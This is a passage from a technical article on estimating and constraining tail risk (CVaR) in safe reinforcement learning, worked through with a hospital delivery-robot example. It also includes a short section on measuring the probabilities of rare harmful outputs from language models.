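where $v$ is the VaR, $s$ measures the spread and $c$ depends on the distribution. The sample size now grows as $1/\alpha^2$. A hospital can't turn this into a number of deliveries, because it doesn't know $c$. The earlier bound by Kolla and colleagues has a further limitation for safety, since it covers only estimates that are too high. The hospital should worry more about estimates that are too low.

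Heavy-tailed costs make estimation harder still. If the mean of $C^p$ is finite for some $p$ between 1 and 2, an estimator from Prashanth and colleagues that discards very large costs requires a number of samples that grows as $\alpha^{-p/(p-1)}$. Mulumudi and colleagues find the same growth for the plug-in estimator and prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can do better without stronger assumptions.

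The table gives the number of episodes each rate requires as a multiple of the number it requires at $\alpha=1$, where CVaR is the ordinary mean. The allowed error and everything else about the costs stay fixed.

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Bounded costs ($1/\alpha$) | Light tails, or heavy tails with $p=2$ ($1/\alpha^2$) | Heavy tails with $p=1.5$ ($1/\alpha^3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
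| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

These are growth rates of upper bounds, so a particular policy may need far fewer episodes. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (2023) shows that estimating either a mean or a CVaR to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many. The extra difficulty of CVaR comes from $\alpha$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) explains a factor of $1/\alpha$ intuitively by noting that only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes enters the average.

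A's costs are bounded, which is the easiest case in the table, but they are close to the worst case for finite variance. An adversary trying to mislead someone who has $n$ samples would choose an event with a probability of about $1/n$, so that the sample often misses it, and make it as costly as the variance allows. The mean of A's squared cost is about 100, so for 10,000 samples the adversary would choose a cost of $\sqrt{100\times10{,}000}=1{,}000$ with probability 0.0001, which matches the cost and probability of A's collision.

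### The rule of three

If a policy hits someone with probability $p$ on each delivery, the chance of $n$ deliveries in a row without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% at about $n=3/p$, because $\ln 20$ is almost 3. So a hospital needs about $3/p$ collision-free deliveries to claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below $p$. For its limit of one collision in 100,000 deliveries, it needs about 300,000. At 200 deliveries a day this takes about four years, and a single collision in that time raises the requirement to about 474,000. The calculation assumes that deliveries are independent and the policy stays the same, so strictly speaking, the count restarts after each training update.

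The estimator that Prashanth and colleagues use for heavy tails ignores any cost above a cap that rises with the number of deliveries so far. With the settings that suit A at 95% confidence, the cap reaches 1,000 at about the 29,900th delivery, close to the 30,000 that the rule $3/p$ gives for A. Until then, the estimator discards every collision. Its error bound is still valid, but a designer who used it on a short trial would remove the only evidence of severe harm.

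Catastrophes make up a share $p/\alpha$ of the tail, so their severity affects CVaR most when $\alpha$ is close to $p$. The tail of a sample of $n$ deliveries then contains about $pn$ deliveries, which is also the expected number of catastrophes in the sample. With fewer than about 30,000 deliveries, A's sample contains fewer than three catastrophes on average. A larger $\alpha$ puts more deliveries in the tail, but the added ones are wall brushes, which carry no information about collisions. For example, at $\alpha=0.1$, 100 deliveries put ten in the tail, but there is a 99% chance that none of the ten is a collision. The hospital would need 100,000 deliveries to get ten in the tail at $\alpha=0.0001$, where nearly all of them would be collisions.

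### Fitting a curve to the largest costs

Extreme value theory tries to estimate events beyond the largest one in the data. Its main theorem for this purpose concerns the excess over a threshold $t$. For many distributions, as $t$ rises, the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(C-t>x\mid C>t)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\beta$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly it falls. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at a maximum cost, and the limit $\xi\to0$ gives an exponential tail. After fitting both parameters to the excesses in a sample, a designer can estimate the probability of costs that nobody has yet observed.

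Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this into training. Their algorithm, EVO, takes the mean episode cost as the threshold and fits the curve to the costs above it. It then chooses a high quantile of the fitted excess, adds it to the mean and requires the sum to stay within the budget. Suppose the mean is 15, 40% of episodes cost more than that, and the fit gives $\xi=0.2$ and $\beta=10$. The cost that only 2% of episodes exceed is then

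$$15+\frac{10}{0.2}\Big(\big(\tfrac{0.02}{0.4}\big)^{-0.2}-1\Big)\approx 56.$$

This limits VaR rather than CVaR.

EVO also replays episodes with unusually high costs or rewards more often, and adds data from older policies to the fit. Gao and colleagues tested it on simulated navigation and running tasks with a cost budget of 25, six training runs per method and ten million steps per run. In the navigation tasks, EVO soon brought the cost under budget and kept it there, with returns close to those of Achiam and colleagues' expected-cost algorithm. On one task, the expected-cost algorithm got a higher return but exceeded the budget. Replacing EVO's fitted margin with a fixed one kept the cost down but reduced the return, and removing preferential replay also hurt performance. Gao and colleagues describe the results as zero constraint violations, but their training curves show average costs,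 so a few very costly episodes could still have occurred.

The main fits used only 20 samples, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. They also used the mean as the threshold, which is low given that the theorem behind the generalized Pareto curve concerns high thresholds. In a statistical test of fit, the generalized Pareto curve matched the training costs better than a normal distribution did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can fit poorly when extreme and ordinary costs differ only slightly, and suggest transforming the costs to widen the gap.

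They also prove that EVO estimates a quantile with lower variance than standard quantile regression does. They compare the two methods at equal numbers of samples, although EVO's fit uses only episodes above the threshold. By their formulas, EVO's variance in the example above is 39% of the standard method's when the numbers of samples are equal, but 97% when the numbers of episodes are equal. Most of the practical gain must therefore come from the assumed curve and the older data.

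The way EVO reuses older data is questionable because it preserves the mean cost but distorts the tail. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to take an action, the correction halves the recorded cost. A collision with a cost of 1,000 is then counted as a cost of 500 at the old frequency, when it should be counted as 1,000 at half that frequency.

Even a perfect fitting procedure would fail on policy A if the sample contained no collisions, because every cost above the mean would be exactly 1. The best-fitting curve would then end at 1 and assign zero probability to a collision. Extreme value theory works when large harms are bigger versions of small ones, as with water levels or long runs of unsafe steps, but hitting a person is a different kind of event from brushing a wall.

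### Making severe events more frequent

Importance sampling makes collisions more common in a simulator, then corrects for this by weighting each outcome. If an outcome $x$ has probability $q(x)$ in the altered simulation and $p(x)$ in reality, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose the altered simulation makes collisions 100 times as frequent as they are under A, so each has a weight of 0.01. In 10,000 simulated deliveries there will be about 100 collisions, which gives an estimated rate of $100\times0.01/10{,}000=0.0001$. The typical error of this estimate is about 10%, compared with 100% for ordinary sampling.

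The altered simulation must be able to produce every harmful outcome that can happen in reality. Suppose half of A's collisions come from patients stepping out of doorways and half from sensor faults, but the simulator leaves out the faults. The estimate will settle at half the true rate, and more simulation will make the designer more confident in the wrong number. If the simulator includes faults but doesn't make them more frequent, most samples will still contain none.

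In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to language models. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model. They first tested five models on 313 harmful requests and showed that sampling one response per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once. After 10,000 responses per request, the share of requests that had drawn at least one harmful response was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

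Importance sampling matched the estimates from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities around 0.0001 from 500 responses. However, Angell and colleagues excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates, such as the $5\times10^{-12}$ they report for one request to the model Phi-4. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 0.0015, so even an accurate probability for one prompt may not predict the probability of harm when users phrase it differently. The method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm.

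Searching for failures is useful, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one does not reveal its probability. Replaying high-cost cases has the same limitation. If a record of 10,000 deliveries contains one collision and training replays it 100 times as often as each of the others, the policy gets more practice at avoiding such a collision, but the hospital still has evidence of only one. If the hospital estimates CVaR from the replayed data without reweighting, A's estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ rises to about 100.

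### A bound from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality avoids looking at the tail directly. For costs with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any $s>0$,

$$P(C\ge\mu+s)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

The probability of exceeding a budget $d$ is therefore at most $\alpha$ whenever

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\le d.$$

The left-hand side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. At $\alpha=0.1$, it is 30.4 for A and 2.4 for B. This bound and the measure that adds a share of the variance to the mean both separate A from B clearly, whereas CVaR does not.

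*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses this condition in an algorithm called Canary. Its authors, Tangri and Calliess, compare it with a CVaR constraint and with an indicator constraint, which counts the share of episodes that exceed the budget. Their comparison uses relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. For $N$ episodes, this is proportional to

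- $1/(pN)$ for the indicator, where $p$ is the probability of exceeding the budget,
- $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR,
- $1/(fN)$ for Cantelli, where $f$ is the probability of any cost at all.

If most episodes have some cost, $f$ is large and the Cantelli estimate stays steady however small $\alpha$ becomes. The other two estimates get noisier as $\alpha$ shrinks and the safety requirement gets stricter.

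Tangri and Calliess tested this on three simulated tasks, allowing at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. The table gives the share of 30 training runs that met this requirement, averaged over the second half of training, with the mean return in brackets.

| Task | Canary | CVaR constraint (CVaR-CPO) | Indicator constraint (CPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt: run forward with limited battery use | 100% (81) | 0% (123) | 0% (203) |
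| PointGoal: reach a target among hazards | 87% (4.0) | 87% (6.4) | 0% (12.1) |
| IcyLake: cross a grid while avoiding icy tiles | 87% (0.67) | 53% (0.93) | 7% (0.96) |

Canary was at least as reliable as the other two on every task but earned less reward. On EcoAnt, it exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of episodes, a tenth of what the requirement allowed. Cantelli's inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, so it is usually too cautious for the actual one. Every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal still violated the Cantelli constraint at the end, and those that met the real requirement did so because the inequality was stricter than necessary.

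Assuming a normal distribution instead of using the inequality, as Yang and colleagues do in *WCSAC*, would remove this caution but can be dangerous. On EcoAnt, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million.

For policy A, the Cantelli estimate loses its advantage. Tangri and Calliess assume that, among episodes with some cost, the squared costs do not vary too much relative to their average. This is reasonable for battery use but fails for A, because almost all of A's mean squared cost comes from one delivery in 10,000. The relative variance of the estimated mean squared cost is about $9{,}900/N$, nearly the same as the indicator's $10{,}000/N$. In a sample of 100 deliveries without a collision, A's Cantelli bound at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 1.7, so A again looks safer than B.

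### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Even when a language model's response to a prompt is harmless, the developer can measure how likely a harmful one was, which is information that a collision record lacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict how a model will behave over many more prompts than the developer has tested.

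One method is to rank the prompts in a test set by their probability of producing the harmful behaviour and fit a line to the ten highest, on a transformed scale. Extending the line gives an estimate of the worst prompt's probability in a larger set. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same factor, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Developers can therefore forecast failures in a larger deployment even from a test in which every response was harmless.

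Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 100,000 generated prompts per substance and several Claude models. In 72% of cases, their forecast of the worst prompt's probability was within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. These forecasts are rough, but they were more accurate than a log-normal fit to all the prompts, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

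To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful response or a keyword in it, which is only a proxy for whether the model gives useful instructions. The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to rank highest. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, but real attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working.

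The same idea could help with the hospital robot. If its designer recorded how close it came to each person, they could fit an extreme value distribution to the near misses. The cost function loses this information because it assigns the same low cost to passing a patient at two centimetres as at two metres. Even with the distances recorded, the extrapolation would cover only the kinds of collision that near misses usually precede.

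### Comparing two CVaR forecasts

Suppose two cost networks predict different CVaRs for the same robot. If they predicted the mean instead, the designer could compare their squared errors, because the true mean minimises the expected squared error. A quantity with such a score is called elicitable. VaR is elicitable, but Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that CVaR alone is not. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) summarises his argument, which relies on how a measure behaves when two distributions are mixed.

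For example, suppose each of the robot's deliveries has a cost of 2 on one ward, while on another 1% of deliveries have a cost of 20 and the rest have none. At $\alpha=0.1$, its CVaR is 2 on both wards. A score that made 2 the best forecast for each ward would also make it the best forecast for a robot equally likely to serve either ward, because the expected score for the mixture is the average of the expected scores for the two wards. But the CVaR of the mixture is $(0.005\times20+0.095\times2)/0.1=2.9$, so no score can make the CVaR the best forecast in all three cases.

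Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way around this problem by scoring VaR and CVaR as a pair, which means each network has to predict both numbers. They and Gneiting apply this method to forecast testing in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015). The problem affects only comparisons between forecasts, and the designer can still test whether a single forecast is consistent with the data. Neither kind of test solves the shortage of severe events, because until a collision occurs, a network that ignores collisions will tend to score better than one that allows for them.

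### Harm that is missing from the data

Let A₀ be a policy that brushes walls as often as A but never hits anyone. At $\alpha=0.0001$, the CVaR is 1,000 for A and 1 for A₀. In 99% of samples of 100 deliveries, A hits nobody, and its record looks just like one from A₀. Any method that uses only the record then gives both policies the same estimate, which is badly wrong for at least one of them. Fitting a curve, weighting the data or computing a bound can't fix this without information from outside the record.

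The hospital can supply some of that information itself. Suppose it knows that a collision costs 1,000, that nothing else costs more than 1, and that $n$ deliveries have passed without a collision. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the collision rate is at most $3/n$. Counting collisions at that rate and filling the rest of the tail with wall brushes gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le 1+\frac{3}{\alpha n}\times 999,$$

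as long as $3/n$ is no larger than $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is about 301 after 100 clean deliveries and 4 after 10,000. It reaches 2 only after about 30,000. This is a much more honest summary of a short trial than the plug-in estimate of 1.0.

However, both the figure of 1,000 and the decision to include collisions are the hospital's judgements. If the robot could also block a fire door during an evacuation, and nobody has thought to give this a cost, the bound does not cover it.

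## Training a policy under a tail constraint

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, a policy meets a CVaR budget of $d$ exactly when some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big]\le d,$$

so training can adjust $t$ along with the policy. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built an algorithm on this idea that later work often starts from. For a robot that earns rewards, the problem becomes

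$$\max_{\pi,\,t}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\Big(t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)_+\big]-d\Big).$$

This is the earlier Lagrangian with one extra variable and the excess over $t$ in place of the cost. Chow and colleagues discount the costs, but the examples below use undiscounted totals.

### One training iteration

Suppose the hospital wants the robot's CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ to be at most 5, and training is at $t=1.5$ and $\lambda=2$. The robot makes ten deliveries. Five have a cost of 0, two have a cost of 1, and the other three have costs of 2, 4 and 8. The mean cost is 1.6, but the worst two deliveries average 6, so the robot is over the limit of 5. The algorithm now makes three updates, all from this batch and the old values of $t$ and $\lambda$.

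The threshold update compares the share of deliveries that cost at least $t$ with $\alpha$:

$$t\leftarrow t-\eta_t\,\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\text{share with }C\ge t}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Here the share is 0.3, so $t$ is too low. A step size of $\eta_t=1$ raises $t$ to $1.5-2\times(1-0.3/0.2)=2.5$. Exactly two of the ten deliveries cost more than 2.5, so another batch with the same costs would leave $t$ unchanged.

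For the policy update, each delivery gets a score of $R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C-t)_+$, where $R$ is its total reward. The update changes the log-probability of the delivery's actions in proportion to this score. The table compares the penalties to those under an expected-cost constraint with the same multiplier.

| Cost of the delivery | Number of deliveries | Penalty under an expected-cost constraint, $\lambda=2$ | Penalty under the CVaR constraint, $t=1.5$, $\lambda=2$ | Next iteration, $t=2.5$, $\lambda=2.5$ |
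|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 25 | 18.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 65 | 68.75 |

The multiplier update estimates CVaR as the threshold $t$ plus the average excess divided by $\alpha$. The three excesses are 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5, so the estimate is $1.5+9.5/(0.2\times10)=6.25$. With a step size of 0.4, $\lambda$ rises to $2+0.4\times(6.25-5)=2.5$. The estimate is slightly above the batch's CVaR of 6 because $t$ has not yet reached its best value.

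Chow and colleagues update $t$ fastest and $\lambda$ slowest, and shrink all the step sizes over time. The threshold $t$ can then settle near the VaR of the current policy before the policy changes much, and the policy can adapt to the current $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes much. If $\lambda$ settles at its upper limit, the algorithm doubles the limit and continues.

The threshold update contains $\lambda$ as a factor, so $t$ stops changing whenever $\lambda$ is zero and may be out of date when the policy becomes riskier. This is fairly harmless, since a wrong $t$ can only overstate the batch's CVaR.

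### Learning from the worst episodes

A delivery that costs less than $t$ has no excess, so it adds nothing to the cost part of the policy gradient, though it still affects the policy through its reward. In a batch of $N$ deliveries, only about $\alpha N$ contribute to the cost gradient, each with a weight of $1/\alpha$. If the excesses are about as large at every $\alpha$, the variance of this gradient is proportional to $1/(\alpha N)$. A batch at $\alpha=0.1$ must then be ten times as large as one at $\alpha=1$ to give the same variance.

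Learning can also stall. Policy A's CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ stays at 1.999 if the robot halves its wall brushes from 30% of deliveries to 15%, because single brushes still fill the rest of the tail. CVaR starts to fall only when fewer than 10% of deliveries have any cost. Once $t$ has settled at 1, a single brush has no excess over $t$, so the 99% of 100-delivery batches without a collision give a cost gradient of zero. An expected-cost constraint would reward the robot for every brush it avoids.

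Giving each delivery a single score also adds noise. If the robot hits someone at step 500 of 1,000, the update discourages the 500 harmless actions that follow as strongly as the swerve that caused the collision. These errors cancel over many deliveries, but Chow and colleagues warn that the variance can be high when episodes are long. They also propose actor-critic versions, in which a critic predicts future costs from each situation and the policy (the actor) can change after every step.

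*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines the threshold and multiplier with PPO to make robots less sensitive to faulty observations and changes in their surroundings. The method constrains the tail of low rewards instead of a separate cost, and adjusts the limit during training according to recent returns. The hospital could not use this version as it stands to enforce a fixed collision budget.

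### Critics that predict the tail

Most later algorithms use a neural critic, and they differ in how it represents the tail. In WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, one network predicts the mean $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, and another predicts its variance $V(s,a)$. If the future cost is normally distributed, then

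$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ its $\alpha$-quantile. The factor before the square root is 0.80 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.755 at $\alpha=0.1$. The policy maximises its predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times this CVaR, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

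The variance network learns from one step at a time, as the mean network does. With primes for the next step and $c$ for the current cost, its target is

$$V(s,a)=c^2+2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q']+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V'+(Q')^2\big]-Q(s,a)^2.$$

The first three terms give the mean squared future cost, and the last subtracts the square of the mean. WCSAC can therefore reuse stored steps, whereas the trajectory method of Chow and colleagues needs new episodes for every update.

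Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, warn that the normal assumption can underestimate the tail. For policies A and B, it can err in either direction:

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR of A | Normal formula for A | CVaR of B | Normal formula for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.999 | 18.0 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 10.99 | 27.1 | 2 | 2.17 |
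| 0.001 | 100.9 | 34.1 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 40.0 | 2 | 3.03 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, the normal formula separates A from B much better than CVaR does, because variance depends on the square of the collision cost. But at tail fractions of 0.001 and 0.0001, the formula greatly understates A's CVaR. All these figures assume that the critic has learned the correct variance, which for A comes almost entirely from one delivery in 10,000.

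Yang and colleagues' 2022 version replaces the two networks with a quantile critic, a single network that takes a state, an action and a fraction $u$, and predicts the $u$-quantile of future cost. In the training loss for the 90th percentile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. Averaging the predictions for random values of $u$ between $1-\alpha$ and 1 gives CVaR without assuming any shape for the cost distribution.

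In a toy game used to compare the two critics, a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission, and the traces left behind count as the cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is approximately normally distributed. In the other, spies who have gathered too little information retire after five missions, so the totals cluster around two values. At $\alpha=0.1$, both critics kept the spy within its CVaR budget in the first version, but only the quantile critic did so in the second.

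On harder navigation tasks, the normal critic sometimes converged to an estimate below the budget while the real costs stayed above it. The multiplier then fell to a small value and the policy stopped becoming safer. This is a serious weakness of using the critic's estimate to set the penalty for harm.

Keswani and colleagues' 2026 algorithm uses a quantile critic to guide the policy but sets $\lambda$ from the actual CVaR of recent episode totals. They prove that the critic's CVaR is off by at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\delta$ is the root mean squared error of its quantiles, but calculating $\delta$ requires knowing the true distribution. For A, a critic that predicts a cost of 1 for the top 30% of deliveries is right at every quantile except the last 0.01%, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.001$ is 99.9 too low.

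### Small steps instead of a multiplier

Kim and Oh (2022) avoid the multiplier in *TRC* because it can oscillate. Like Achiam and colleagues' expected-cost algorithm, TRC solves a small constrained problem at each update. It searches the trust region, the set of policies close to the current one, for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps predicted CVaR within the budget.

To make that prediction without running each candidate policy, TRC reweights recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take them. It predicts the mean cost $\hat J_C$ and the mean squared cost $\hat J_S$, then applies the normal formula:

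$$\hat J_C+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{\hat J_S-\hat J_C^{\,2}}\le d.$$

Suppose the current policy has a mean cost of 10 and a mean squared cost of 125, so its standard deviation is 5 and its predicted CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 18.8. A candidate has a lower mean of 9 but a mean squared cost of 130, which gives a standard deviation of 7 and a predicted CVaR of 21.3. Under a budget of 20, TRC rejects the candidate, even though the candidate meets every expected-cost limit that the current policy meets.

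Under the normality assumption, Kim and Oh prove that the new policy's CVaR is at most the prediction above plus a term that grows with the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state. Keeping this term would force tiny steps, so the practical algorithm drops it and replaces the curved constraint with a linear approximation. The proof therefore does not guarantee that an actual update satisfies the CVaR constraint. If no nearby policy meets the approximate constraint, TRC ignores reward for that update and only reduces the predicted CVaR.

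TRC learns only from fresh data. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2022), Kim and Oh extended it to reuse older data and made the trust region shrink as the current policy moves away from the policies that produced that data. This version still assumes normally distributed costs and drops the corresponding error term.

They defend the assumption partly by arguing that sampling methods such as Chow and colleagues' can become less accurate when the state has many dimensions. This seems overstated for estimating CVaR, because the error of an estimate from $n$ episode totals depends on $n$, $\alpha$ and the distribution of those totals, whatever the dimension of the state. The concern is more reasonable for the policy gradient, which requires working out how much individual actions contributed to a total.

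### When the best plan changes midway

A plan can have the best CVaR at the start of an episode but not when CVaR is recalculated halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it does not arise with the mean.

Suppose a delivery has two legs. The first leg costs 4 in 40% of deliveries and nothing in the rest. On the second leg, the robot has the same choice as in the coin-toss example, between a corridor that always costs 1 and a lift that costs 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The hospital judges the total cost by its CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$.

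The best plan is to take the lift after a bad first leg and the corridor after a good one. The total cost is then 7 in 10% of deliveries, 4 in 30% and 1 in 60%, so its CVaR is $(0.1\times7+0.3\times4+0.1\times1)/0.5=4.0$. The lift is better after a bad first leg because every such delivery is already in the worst half, so only the mean of its remaining cost matters, and the lift has the lower mean, 0.75 against 1.

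Suppose the first leg has gone badly and the robot recalculates. Over the worst half of the remaining outcomes, the average cost is 1 for the corridor and 1.5 for the lift. Adding the cost of 4 already incurred to both options does not change the comparison, so the robot takes the corridor. If it always does this, the CVaR of the whole delivery rises from 4.0 to 4.2.

One remedy is to let the policy track the cost so far. Chow and colleagues cite a result by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott that the best policy needs only the time, the current state and the accumulated cost, rather than the full history. Their actor-critic algorithms therefore add a remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at $t$ and falls with each cost, and the robot receives a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ for each unit by which the allowance ends below zero. With discounting, they also divide the allowance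 by $\gamma$ at each step, because the same harm counts for less when it happens later.

In the two-leg example, the best threshold is $t=1$. After a bad first leg, the allowance is −3, so every further unit of cost adds to the penalty and the robot takes the lift, which has the lower mean cost. After a good first leg, the allowance is 1. The corridor's cost just fits within that, while the lift's would exceed it by 2 a quarter of the time, so the robot takes the corridor. The same rule picks the right route in both cases, which a policy based only on the robot's position cannot do.

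This remedy makes the state larger and makes the robot's behavior in the same corridor depend on what happened earlier. That can look perverse, because a robot that has used up its allowance no longer accounts for how variable further harm could be, even though the patients it meets next have just as much to lose.

The alternative is a nested risk measure, which Lee and colleagues describe as applying the measure again at each stage and trace to work by Andrzej Ruszczyński. The designer first replaces the second leg with its CVaR, adds the cost of the first leg, and then takes the CVaR of the result. After a bad first leg, for instance, the lift counts as $4+1.5=5.5$ and the corridor as 5. The usual calculation over whole totals is called static, and the two can rank plans differently:

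| Route after a bad first leg | Route after a good first leg | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Corridor | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Corridor | Corridor | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Lift | Lift | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Corridor | Lift | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The corridor ranks better under the nested measure in both cases, and it still does when the robot reaches the point of choosing. The robot's policy doesn't need to record the accumulated cost. But a nested budget limits a different quantity from the CVaR of the total cost, and is often, though not always, stricter. A nested budget of 4.5 rules out the plan with the lowest static CVaR and allows the one with the highest.

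Nested CVaR can become extremely conservative over many stages. Suppose each of ten legs independently has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1. At $\alpha=0.1$, the static CVaR of the total is about 2.85, while the nested value is 10, the cost of harm on every leg, which happens once in ten billion deliveries. A hospital that wants to limit the worst tenth of its deliveries should use the static measure and carry the allowance in the state. Nesting makes more sense if the hospital wants the robot to be equally cautious from every point onward.

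### The critic's tail and the evaluator's tail

WCSAC and TRC use neither remedy. WCSAC formally defines a safe policy as one that keeps the CVaR of future cost within the budget at every step, regardless of the cost so far. An evaluator instead adds up each episode's costs without discounting and averages the worst totals, so a policy can pass one test and fail the other.

Discounting makes the measured cost depend on when unsafe steps occur. Yang and colleagues convert an episode budget into a discounted one by assuming that cost accumulates evenly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. But a robot's 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of 22.2 if they all come at the start, and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly correct, but expect it to be approximately right because the algorithm calculates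 discounted cost from every stored step, not only from the beginning.

Starting from every stored step creates another mismatch, because the multiplier update averages the critic's CVaR over those steps. Suppose one ward in ten is so crowded that every delivery there costs 20, while deliveries to other wards cost nothing. Over whole deliveries, CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 20. If the state identifies the ward, an accurate critic predicts a CVaR of 20 for the crowded ward and 0 for the others. Leaving discounting aside, these predictions average 2, the same as the ordinary mean. The policy would then appear to meet a budget of 5, although the worst tenth of deliveries cost 20 each. Computing CVaR for each prompt and then averaging over prompts has the same effect.

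Keswani and colleagues' multiplier would respond to the 20 because it uses whole-episode totals. Their policy update still relies on the critic's discounted prediction for each state and action, so the policy learns to reduce a different tail from the one the evaluator measures and the multiplier responds to.

### A duality guarantee and its conditions

Lee and colleagues give a stronger theoretical result by changing what the constraint measures. Because they take the tail over individual steps, weighted by the discount, the excess over $t$ can enter the calculation at every step. For a fixed $t$, a step with cost $c$ has a modified cost of

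$$t+\frac{1}{\alpha}(c-t)_+,$$

and the constraint becomes an ordinary limit on the expected discounted sum. The same step works for other optimized certainty equivalents. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy, without an allowance in the state. They use PPO, and update $t$ and $\lambda$ in an outer loop.

Their main theorem concerns the duality gap, the difference between the best reward a policy can earn within the budget and the reward a Lagrangian method calculates. The two can differ because the original problem chooses a policy that has to meet the budget, while the Lagrangian method in effect sets the multiplier first and then chooses the policy. The reward it calculates can therefore be higher than any policy within the budget can earn. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for expected-cost constraints under mild conditions. Roughly, this is because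 a robot can choose at random between a fast policy that exceeds the budget and a slow one well below it, and its mean cost is the average of theirs.

CVaR does not average in this way. In the earlier example of a robot serving two wards, CVaR was 2 on each ward but 2.9 on a mixture of the two. For a fixed $t$, however, the modified cost is an ordinary mean, so it does average. Lee and colleagues therefore get a zero gap at each suitable $t$ and then search for the best $t$. With a neural network that can imitate any policy to within $\varepsilon$, the remaining gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

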